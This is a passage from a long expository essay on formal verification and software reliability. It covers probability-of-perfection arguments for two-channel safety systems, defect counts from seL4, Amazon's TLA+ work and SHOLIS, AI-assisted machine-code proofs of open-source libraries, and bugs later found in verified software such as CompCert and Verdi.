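He leaves wrong requirements out of the calculation, although he calls them the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. His reason is that a mistake in the safety case would undermine the whole system, not just the proved program. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but anyone quoting a failure rate for the system still has to add that risk back in.

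Ladkin's *The Use of Formal Methods* describes more mundane possibilities. The developers may have changed the design after somebody proved it correct, or a student intern may have done the proof and misunderstood what the tool had checked. An assessor therefore learns little about the probability of imperfection from knowing that a company "used formal methods".

### Learning from use without failures

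Experience can strengthen the initial belief. Let π be the assessor's probability that the program is perfect, and suppose that an imperfect version would fail on each demand (each occasion when it has to act) with probability *q*. A perfect program is certain to survive *n* demands, while an imperfect one survives them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, after *n* demands without a failure the probability of perfection is

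*π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − q)ⁿ).*

If π is 90 percent and an imperfect program would fail once in 1,000 demands, 5,000 demands without a failure raise the probability of perfection to 99.93 percent. If it would fail only once in a million demands, the probability rises only to 90.04 percent. Successful operation is good evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones.

Rare failures are also unlikely to occur in the near future. Starting from π = 90 percent, the chance that the program survives another 5,000 demands is at least 97.4 percent, whatever the value of *q*. The chance is lowest when *q* is about 1 in 7,000, because a program with that failure rate could plausibly have run without failure so far and still fail in the next 5,000 demands. An assessor who gives no weight to perfection, and considers every value of *q* from 0 to 1 equally likely, would put the chance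 at only about 50 percent.

The result depends heavily on the initial 90 percent, which has to come from evidence such as a proof. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) develops practical ways to combine such evidence with evidence about failure probabilities. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) also models how the probability of perfection changes as failure-free operation accumulates. It defines perfection for a specific operating environment, so a program moved to a different one needs a new assessment.

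### Two channels

Littlewood's work on perfection grew out of a problem with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, or channels, and either can shut it down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no defects, so it was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is much simpler and does not depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby set out to calculate how reliable such a pair is, assuming that both channels could be software.

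Let A be an ordinary channel that fails on a demand with probability *p*A, and let B be a simple, formally verified channel that is imperfect with probability *p*B. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

*P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails | B is imperfect) × pB.*

Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about the program and does not change from one demand to the next. If the assessor already knows *p*A, learning that B is imperfect gives no further information about whether A will fail this time. The first factor is therefore just *p*A, and

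*P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.*

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 10 million demands. Testing can support the figure for A, while the figure for B comes mainly from proof.

The same multiplication would be wrong for two ordinary channels with known failure rates. If A fails, the demand is probably difficult, so B is more likely to fail too. The argument based on perfection avoids this problem by pessimistically assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

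The bound also assumes that either channel can make the system safe on its own, that the two share almost no equipment, that the safety requirement is right, and that the tests of A match real demands. The calculation ignores hardware faults and covers only failures to act, so it leaves out the additional false alarms from a second channel, which can be expensive or dangerous.

In practice the assessor does not know *p*A and *p*B, and doubts about one may be correlated with doubts about the other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developers understood the reactor well, in which case neither channel has a defect. Otherwise, A fails once in 5,000 demands and B has a 1 in 500 chance of being imperfect. The averages are still 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but the average of their product is 1 in 5 million, twice the earlier bound. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability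 of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, accept that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some common cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, defeats both channels. They assume that the system is then certain to fail, which gives

*P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,*

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates if there is no common cause. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, borrowing from British nuclear practice, which recommends that assessors never claim a lower probability than this for common causes.

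| Common cause, C | A fails, PA | B is imperfect, PB | Bound on system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1 in 10 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | about 1 in 50,000 |

The last row uses Littlewood and Rushby's own example figures. In the second and third rows, the common cause accounts for nearly all the risk, so even certainty that B is perfect would hardly improve the bound. The figure of 1 in 10 million therefore holds only for an assessor who sees almost no chance of a shared mistake.

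Littlewood and Rushby suggest that perhaps people should distrust claims of extremely low failure rates, or that a value of 10⁻⁵ for C may be too pessimistic because it also has to account for any dependence between the assessor's beliefs. They think a value as low as 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for common causes alone. They also describe an alternative method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that does not assume independent beliefs. If an assessor is 95 percent confident that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that *p*B is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. That leaves up to 15 percent doubt, and the method does not give a failure probability for that case.

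### Objections and replies

The obvious weakness is that the probability of imperfection is a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of assessing it and that they have "little idea what values might be assessed in practice", though they consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. One could check such values by counting how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects this information. They also report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, believing that they waste resources and invite self-delusion.

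They reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. Disagreements about the best way to certify software are about which method makes accidents less frequent, and that is a question about probabilities. An honest calculation may also give little reason for confidence in a system before it enters service, which they think is useful to know. This is a good defence of using probabilities, but it does not show that 10⁻³ is the right one for a particular proof. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to test whether confidence that software has no faults leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation. He noted that merely counting failures would not work, because nobody expects to see any in software of this quality.

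A more concrete danger is that two systems share the same wrong requirement. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge generated the correct pump commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a mistaken idea of how to tell whether a fuel computer was healthy. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

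They recommend that a monitor check a condition taken from the safety case, such as how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, rather than the detailed requirements of the software it watches. Such a monitor could have raised the alarm much earlier. They argue that it has so little in common with the main system that assessors can reasonably assign shared causes a probability much smaller than 10⁻⁵.

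However, even a perfect monitor can do harm if it checks the wrong condition. In May 1997 an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, stalled repeatedly. Its monitoring system treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The system triggered an automatic reset, as its specification required, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the designers should probably have used a different architecture for this function.

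Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their model for simplicity, arguing that engineers understand them better than design faults and that they contribute little by comparison. They say hardware failures are easy to add. But if a hardware fault disabled both channels once in a million demands, it alone would cause failures at ten times the bound of 1 in 10 million.

A system's safety also depends on its operators. A better monitor on the A340 would have warned the pilots, but they would still have had to follow the right emergency procedure. Littlewood and Rushby bound only the failure probability of a subsystem, which must then be combined in the safety case with the rest of the aircraft, including its crew.

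### Why the argument weakens for a learned component

The argument depends on a precise definition of failure. For a reactor's backup channel, the requirement might be to shut the reactor down whenever the temperature exceeds a limit. For the network that reads X-ray images in the screening service, the requirement would have to define which patterns of pixels show a tumour. Nobody can write a complete definition, and some images may not contain enough information to tell whether a tumour is present.

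If "perfect" means that the network never misses a tumour, the probability of perfection is practically zero. Engineers could instead prove a narrower property, for example that a slight change in brightness never alters the network's answer. But a network with this property can still fail, so the first product in the formula for P(fails) is no longer zero. If the network misses one tumour in ten, and misses the same tumours at every brightness, even a flawless proof of the property does not lower the miss rate.

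In their account of Flight 903, Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between a monitored condition and the real event as a matter of reliability, not perfection, because it varies from one occasion to the next. They do not discuss machine learning, but the match between an image and a diagnosis varies in the same way. An assessor of the network therefore has to estimate a failure rate from tests, with all the limits that Butler and Finelli described. The estimate may also no longer hold when the hospital buys a new scanner. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

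A learned component can still serve as channel A, which needs only a measured failure rate, if a simple verified monitor acts as channel B. This works when the danger is easy to specify, for instance as a minimum distance from an obstacle. It would not help much with missed tumours, because a monitor that could recognise them would have to solve the same problem as the network.

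## Defects found by proving real code

When people try to prove a real program correct, the proof often fails, as the proof of binary search did at the line that computes the midpoint. Someone then has to determine whether the program is wrong or the proof needs another invariant. Several teams counted the defects they found this way, and in 2026 an AI system did the same kind of work on 123 libraries in a few weeks.

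### The seL4 microkernel

An operating-system kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, controls the hardware and keeps programs out of one another's memory, so a defect in it can crash or expose everything else on the machine. seL4 is a very small operating-system kernel, with about 8,700 lines of C. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), seL4's developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input.

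Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) explained how they did this in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*. They described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification stated what each operation does, an executable specification stated in detail how it does it, and the C code did the work. In the proof assistant Isabelle they then proved that

*behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the executable specification ⊆ behaviours of the abstract specification.*

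The C code can therefore do nothing that the abstract specification forbids.

The team first proved the link between the two specifications. This led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of these changes corrected mistakes in the design or algorithms, such as a missing check on user input, and the rest made the proof easier.

Students using the kernel in projects and engineers moving it to another type of processor had found 16 defects before the team started verifying the C code in earnest. The proof exposed another 144, or about 17 for every thousand lines. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that nobody had updated after a change elsewhere. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first stage had already removed those, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

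The contrast between 16 and 144 somewhat overstates the proof's advantage. The 16 came from early users rather than from thorough testing, and the team had written the C code in about two months. Years of ordinary use would probably have exposed many of the typing errors too.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team thought it could prove a similar kernel in six person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. The team still had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel were correct.

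### Amazon's designs

Amazon's engineers checked only the designs of their systems, which is less work than checking the code. They used TLA+, a notation for describing a system as a set of states and the steps that lead from one to another, such as "machine 2 fails" or "machine 3 takes over". A model checker then explores the possible orders of these steps. The consultancy Thoughtworks mentions replication and fault tolerance in the DynamoDB database as examples of where Amazon used TLA+.

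*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that a model checker found three bugs in the DynamoDB design, which was written in 939 lines of TLA+. One of the bugs had survived design reviews, code reviews and tests. It could lose data, but only after a sequence of at least 35 steps. Even with only two possibilities at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of 35 steps, so it is easy to see why testers missed the bug. In the storage service S3, the model checker found a bug and then another in the first proposed fix.

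Engineers typically needed two or three weeks to learn TLA+ and get useful results. This is far less effort than seL4 required, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. The model checker covers only small versions of the system, with a few machines and a few records, and nobody proved that the code follows the design.

Amazon's engineers also missed a bug in an internal lock manager that they had checked. The lock manager could get stuck, but they had not set the model checker to test whether it kept making progress. Newcombe and colleagues published this failure along with the successes, which makes their account more credible. They also said that the method does not help with another common problem, in which a large system becomes too slow to be useful even though each part follows its rules.

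### Proof and testing on the same project

A list of defects found by proof does not show whether testers could have found them for less money. The best-known attempt to answer this concerns SHOLIS, a British system that advises the crew of a naval ship whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. Defence standards required its developers to use formal methods, and they tested the software as well. They recorded the effort and the faults for each activity, and King, Hammond and colleagues (2000) compared them in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*

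| Activity | Share of all faults found | Share of total effort | Faults per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Tests of single units of code | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Proofs about the code | 5% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Tests of the whole system | 22% | 9.5% | 2.3 |

The roughly 150 proofs about the specification, the written description of the system, were by far the most productive. Proofs about the code, which involved about 9,000 separate conditions, exposed about twice as many faults per unit of effort as unit tests, but only half as many as tests of the whole system.

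These figures come from one project, not an experiment. The activities ran in sequence, so each could find only the faults that earlier ones had left, and the easiest to find had usually been removed by then. The table also counts a spelling mistake in a message the same as a wrong landing limit. The figures suggest that proof was worth its cost on this project, especially before there was much code to test. We cannot tell from them how many faults an equally skilled team would have left if it had spent the whole budget on testing.

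Pfleeger and Hatton came closer to comparing software developed with and without formal methods in *Investigating the Influence of Formal Methods* (1997). They studied an air traffic information system whose developers had designed some parts formally and others informally. The finished system was very reliable, but they found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had improved the code, and they thought thorough testing had contributed to the reliability. But the developers had done little proof, so the result bears more on formal specification than on proof.

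### Turning fuzz tests into specifications

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification firm, reported by far the largest exercise of this kind. They used Anthropic's language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of routines that many programs share for tasks such as reading images or unpacking compressed files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that proof used to be impractical for most projects because it took experts years, but that it no longer is.

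The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzing on open-source software. Fuzzing needs a small test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, perhaps as an image to decode. The fuzzer generates large numbers of these strings and checks for crashes. Each test program is an entry point into the library, and a library can have several.

A fuzz test already contains most of a specification, because its author has decided which routine to call and what must not happen. Only the inputs are a sample. Anthropic and Theorem replaced the sample with all inputs up to a limit, so the statement to prove was roughly:

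*For every input of less than 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on that input in the modelled computer.*

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines a normal exit as one with no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and an assertion is a check that a programmer writes into the code. No fuzzer could try every input below 64 MB, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

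Getting a specification this way takes little work, because the maintainers of each library had already written the hard part for another purpose, but the specification is weak. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a grey rectangle would satisfy it, unless the test contained an assertion about the picture. The faulty screening program would also satisfy it, since it exits normally after leaving out the women aged 70.

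### Proofs about machine code

Claude proved the statement for 239 entry points. The proofs are about the instructions that the processor executes, not the C code that people wrote. The processor is a RISC-V, a type whose design is publicly available. The proofs do not require trust in the compiler, because any mistake it made would appear in the instructions they cover. They also use the machine's arithmetic, in which whole numbers have a size limit. Bentley missed the defect in binary search because his proof assumed no such limit.

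Proving real code also avoids a weakness of quicker methods. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, discuss a case from September 2026 in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude to formalise one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed bug fixes. The two accept that the bugs were real. But a language model that writes a formal model of a program may leave out an error path, and the proofs will not reveal the omission. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program mechanically, or at least running the program and the formal model on the same inputs and comparing the results.

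The disadvantage of proving machine code is that the theorem covers only one compiled version of the library. Most phones and laptops use other types of processor, and a compiler produces different instructions for them from the same C code. A defect in the C code would often appear in every version, so the proof is still good evidence about the other versions, although it does not cover them.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that nobody has to read, because Rocq's kernel checked every one. People still need to read the statement and the models of the processor and of Linux, but these are much shorter.

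The total is about 900 times as long as the seL4 proof, but this does not mean that Claude did 900 times as much work. Proofs about machine code are long because each C statement becomes several instructions, and proofs written by a machine do not need to be short.

### The defects and their repair

A proof cannot succeed if the program really does crash on some input. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several defects that came to light in this way after years of ordinary testing:

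- While unpacking compressed data, a counter could fall below its minimum, which could cause the program to write outside the permitted memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, and only with more than 2 GB of memory.
- One program could read outside its permitted range if operations on files came in a particular order.
- The widely used XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
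- A logical error made it possible to get round a restriction on loading files.

The counter bug is the reverse of the binary search overflow. Subtracting 1 from an unsigned 32-bit counter at 0 gives 4,294,967,295, and a loop that relies on the counter will then run far past the end of its data. The image decoder shows even more clearly why a proof can find a bug that fuzzing misses. Fuzzers mostly use small inputs because they can run more of them, so they were unlikely to reach this case. A proof treats the input's length as an unknown, so 64 MB is no harder to cover than 64 bytes.

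RBC-Ukraine reports hundreds of hidden bugs, but its account comes from another news outlet, so the total is less certain than the individual cases. It is also unclear how much harm the bugs could have done. Few users will open a 64 MB image built to break a decoder, although an attacker might send one.

Claude repaired the bugs and then wrote new proofs for the repaired programs. Some of the 239 theorems are therefore about corrected versions, and people who had installed an older version remained exposed until they updated. A patch can also break something else. The new proof rules out a new crash at the entry point it covers, but it does not rule out a repair that rejects some valid files.

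### How far the 239 proofs reach

The model covers single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, with all their library code built in. It also assumes that Linux behaves in a particular way and that the amount of memory is fixed. These proofs do not address the many serious bugs that depend on two activities overlapping in an unlucky order, as in Amazon's database. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee applies only to the chosen entry points and does not show that the libraries have no other bugs.

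The 239 entry points were also not a random sample. Claude wrote specifications for others but did not manage a proof, and those may well include the most complicated code, where defects are most likely. Anthropic had earlier tested its models on about 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, and 239 is about 3 percent of that number.

In that earlier test, Claude tried to crash the programs and did not have to prove anything. The Mythos Preview model caused 595 crashes of the two mildest grades, in one run on each entry point, and took complete control of the program in ten cases. A language model can therefore expose many defects without proof, and probably with less effort. A proof is worth the extra effort mainly for entry points where nobody finds a crash, because only a proof can show that none is possible within the formal model.

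Anthropic is publishing some of the materials and has invited others to check them. These include the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and parts of the trusted base. Rocq can recheck the published proofs but cannot check whether real Linux behaves as the model of Linux does, so an independent reviewer would do better to concentrate on the model.

### What a proof costs now

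Tan distinguishes the work of writing a specification from that of constructing a proof. Both used to take a lot of effort. In a well-known project in pure mathematics, a team of experts took a month just to state the main intermediate theorem in Lean. For proofs about programs, the length of the proof relative to the code roughly indicates the work involved. This ratio is 23 to 1 for seL4 and 8 to 1 for the verified compiler CompCert, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

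AI has quickly and greatly reduced the second cost. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert reported that Claude could complete many complex steps alone but still needed him as a "project manager" for the whole proof. In May 2026, Tan tested AI tools on Lean tasks from a real cryptographic library, and the first results were weak. Five months later, Anthropic and Theorem had completed their 239 proofs.

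EconoTimes reports that their work took a few weeks. The announcement lists 15 authors. If they had all worked on nothing else for a month, the total would be 1.25 person-years, or about one working day for each entry point. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for a single program. The comparison is crude because it leaves out the price of the computing and any earlier work on the tools. The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty, since the seL4 team proved that each operation does the right thing, while Claude proved that programs do not crash. Even so, the saving is too large for the easier task alone to explain.

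Older proofs also needed ongoing maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes memory routines that he had proved correct seven years earlier. He had not changed the code, but a newer version of the proof tool no longer accepted the proof. He estimated that the repair would take several days and put it off until he gave it to an AI agent. Ochem's employer sells proof tools, so he has an interest in the story, but the problem is familiar. Libraries change every few weeks, and each change can invalidate a proof. A proof that a machine can rewrite overnight is much more useful in practice than one that took an expert a year.

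Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected all this to make formal verification much more common and to move the difficulty to the specification. Metz, a New York Times reporter, found the same hope and difficulty at start-ups that want to verify ordinary applications in hours or days. Someone must first specify how the application should behave, and its designers cannot foresee everything users will do with it.

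The 123-library study does not test this prediction, because fuzz tests supplied the specifications. Anthropic's next study came closer to doing so.

### Twenty-one bugs with and without the rule

A logic bug makes a program break a rule it should follow, such as "Send a letter to every woman who is due." The program often doesn't crash, so testers can't rely on crashes to find these bugs, and the rule may not be written down anywhere. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs.

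According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, researchers collected 21 bugs discovered between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and the other four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each bug was fixed. To succeed, the model had to supply an input on which the old and fixed versions gave different results. It had three runs for each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run.

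The first method was code review, in which Claude read the code and tested suspected bugs. In the second, Claude wrote an informal correctness proof, a step-by-step argument that the code follows its rules, since a failed step might reveal a bug. The third was fuzzing with Claude's help. The fourth was symbolic execution, in which a tool runs the program with unknowns in place of inputs and uses a solver to find inputs that reach a particular point in the code.

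The researchers ran every method twice, first requiring Claude to infer from the code which rule the program should follow, and then telling it the rule.

| Method | Bugs found when Claude had to infer the rule | Bugs found when the researchers supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

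No proof assistant checked the informal proofs. This did little harm for finding bugs, because a claimed bug counted only with an input that exposed it. But an unchecked argument that a program has no bugs is much weaker evidence than a proof that Rocq has accepted. The 21 out of 21 result therefore measures Claude's ability to find bugs and is not direct evidence about formal certification.

With only 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance, but the difference between the two columns is unlikely to be. With the same code and model, giving Claude the rule let informal proofs expose 13 more bugs and code review 9 more. For this model, then, the hard part was working out what the program was supposed to do. This supports Kleppmann's prediction and suggests that making proofs easier to produce will expose few logic bugs in programs whose rules nobody has written down.

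The gap probably overstates the benefit of a specification, however, because the researchers knew each bug and supplied the rule it broke. From that rule, Claude learned both what the program should do and where to look. A team that writes a specification in advance may have several hundred rules without knowing which of them the program breaks, and it may leave out the one that matters.

The researchers also used the methods to look for new bugs. Informal proofs exposed several dozen problems in the compiler for the programming language Rust and more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks whether programs can safely run inside the Linux kernel. In both cases, the rule the software must enforce is general and well known. For instance, the Rust compiler should reject any code written entirely in the safe part of the language that can read memory the program has already freed,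 but Claude found a case where the compiler accepted such code. The method seems to work best where people agreed on the rule long ago.

Claude may have remembered some of the bugs from its training data, so the researchers asked each model about them without showing it the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none when reviewing the code without the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Of all 21 bugs, the same models found one, five and 15. Memory therefore seems to have raised the newer models' scores, but they also did better than older models on bugs that they did not remember.

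### Bugs found and bugs left

Anthropic did most of the counting in both studies, and it has an interest in results that make its models look useful. Critics have already questioned its counts in another project, Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to Anthropic's models to look for vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public register, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Garrity questioned how these numbers fit with the company's claim that 94.2 percent of its findings were real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, examined 34 of the reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

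Those reports are a reason for caution about bug counts, which depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a bug. In the study of logic bugs, for example, Claude also found 316 bugs outside the original 21, but a language model decided which were real and which were duplicates. The reports came without proofs, so they do not cast doubt on the 239 theorems, which anyone with the files can check.

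If most of those 316 are real, they illustrate a more basic limit. They were in older versions of four heavily used and tested programs, and they outnumbered the bugs the researchers had set out to find by 15 to 1. The maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189, which left 127 to report.

A count of bugs found does not reveal how many are left unless one also knows what share of them the method finds. If the share is *p* and the count is *n*, the number left is about

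*n × (1 − p)/p.*

Code review without the rule found 11 of 21 known bugs. If it found the same share of unknown bugs, about 91 would remain for every 100 it found. The true number is probably higher, because bugs that somebody has already found are likely to be the easier ones to find. The 144 defects found in seL4 and the three in DynamoDB prove that the code or the design was worse than people thought, but they don't show how many defects remain either. A large count can mean that the search was thorough or that the program was full of mistakes.

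A completed proof does not depend on any such estimate. If Rocq accepts the theorem about an image decoder, no input below 64 MB can crash the decoder in the modelled computer, however many bugs Claude repaired beforehand. The theorem does not cover other kinds of bugs or other parts of the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that two bugs came to light after someone ran a program with a Lean proof 105 million times, and both were outside what the proof covered.

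## Defects found in software already proved correct

Several researchers have tried to break software that came with a proof of correctness. They found defects in code that the proof did not cover, in the tools that check proofs, and in specifications and formal models.

### A verified compiler under random testing

CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language. Its developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten ordinary compilers with Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs.

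Csmith's developers compiled each program it generated with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. This works only if the C standard allows a single answer, but the standard leaves the meaning of a program undefined in 191 situations, such as when a sum of signed integers overflows. Csmith was hard to build largely because it had to generate complicated programs that avoid all of these situations.

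Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported 325 compiler bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others.

CompCert had bugs too, six of them in its front end, the unproved part that reads the C text. For example, it mistranslated the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and should return 1. The compiled program returned 0, which would happen if the machine treated both sides as unsigned numbers, because −1 would then become 4,294,967,295.

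Two more bugs came from a gap in the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for an offset, so the lowest value it can hold is −32,768. The model omitted this limit, and CompCert produced an offset of −44,432. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected it, so the mistake did not reach a running program. Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes.

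Tests with Csmith found bugs in the middle end of every compiler tested except CompCert. The middle end rearranges a program to make it faster. CompCert's is proved correct, and about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert revealed no bugs there. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the faulty front-end code, and by early 2011 the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code bug.

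The Csmith study is better evidence than most comparisons between verified and ordinary software, because it also compares proved and unproved parts of the same compiler under the same tests. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to expose middle-end bugs, so it tested the proved part most heavily. But Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result does not cover those features.

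Testing also greatly improved the ordinary compilers. In a trial with a million random programs, LLVM's rate of wrong code fell from about 0.2 percent in version 1.9 to 0.0002 percent in version 2.8. The newer figure overstates LLVM's reliability, because its developers had by then fixed many of the bugs that Csmith exposed.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several machines and must stay correct when machines crash or messages go missing. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and spent more than eight months searching for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate.

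The study found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the operating system. Verdi treated each network read as a whole request, so a request that arrived in two pieces crashed the server. It also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A client could inject extra commands by putting a line break in the middle of a request. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components and no shim-layer bugs.

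One of the 11 defects was in code that Verdi's developers had generated from proved source. When a machine fell behind, a function collected the log entries that machine had missed, calling itself once for each entry. If the machine was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof covered the function's output but not its memory use. The phrase "proved code" is therefore slightly misleading, because people prove only particular properties of code.

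The worst tool bug was in the program that managed IronFleet's proofs. This program read only the verifier's first message, which gave the number of errors, and missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. After a crash, it could therefore accept any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. The IronFleet package also contained libraries for the wrong type of machine, which caused such a crash.

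Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, whereas they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They take this as evidence that proof makes protocols more reliable, but warn against comparing total bug counts because the unverified systems had many more features and users. LogCabin, an unverified system similar in size to the verified ones, had only one protocol bug that year, and the difference between one and none is too small to be much evidence.

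In a message to a system safety mailing list titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that formally verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques. He asked, "Given X resources, which technique produces the most reliable software?" The study cannot show this, because no other team worked with the same budget.

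Fonseca and colleagues give a good reason to expect fewer bugs in proved code. A single mistake by a programmer is enough to put a bug in unproved code, but the mistake survives in proved code only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that hides it.

### A compression program and a helicopter

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is:

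*For any data of less than 1 GB, decompressing the compressed data returns the original data.*

A program that did not compress anything would also satisfy this, but further proofs cover the compression method.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which Claude was told to attack a program that had been proved correct in Lean. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that Claude would not know about the proofs and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

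Both bugs involve a 156-byte ZIP file whose stated data size is enormous. The module that reads ZIP archives requested that much memory without checking the stated size against the file's actual size, and the program crashed. The agents had not stated or proved any theorem about this module.

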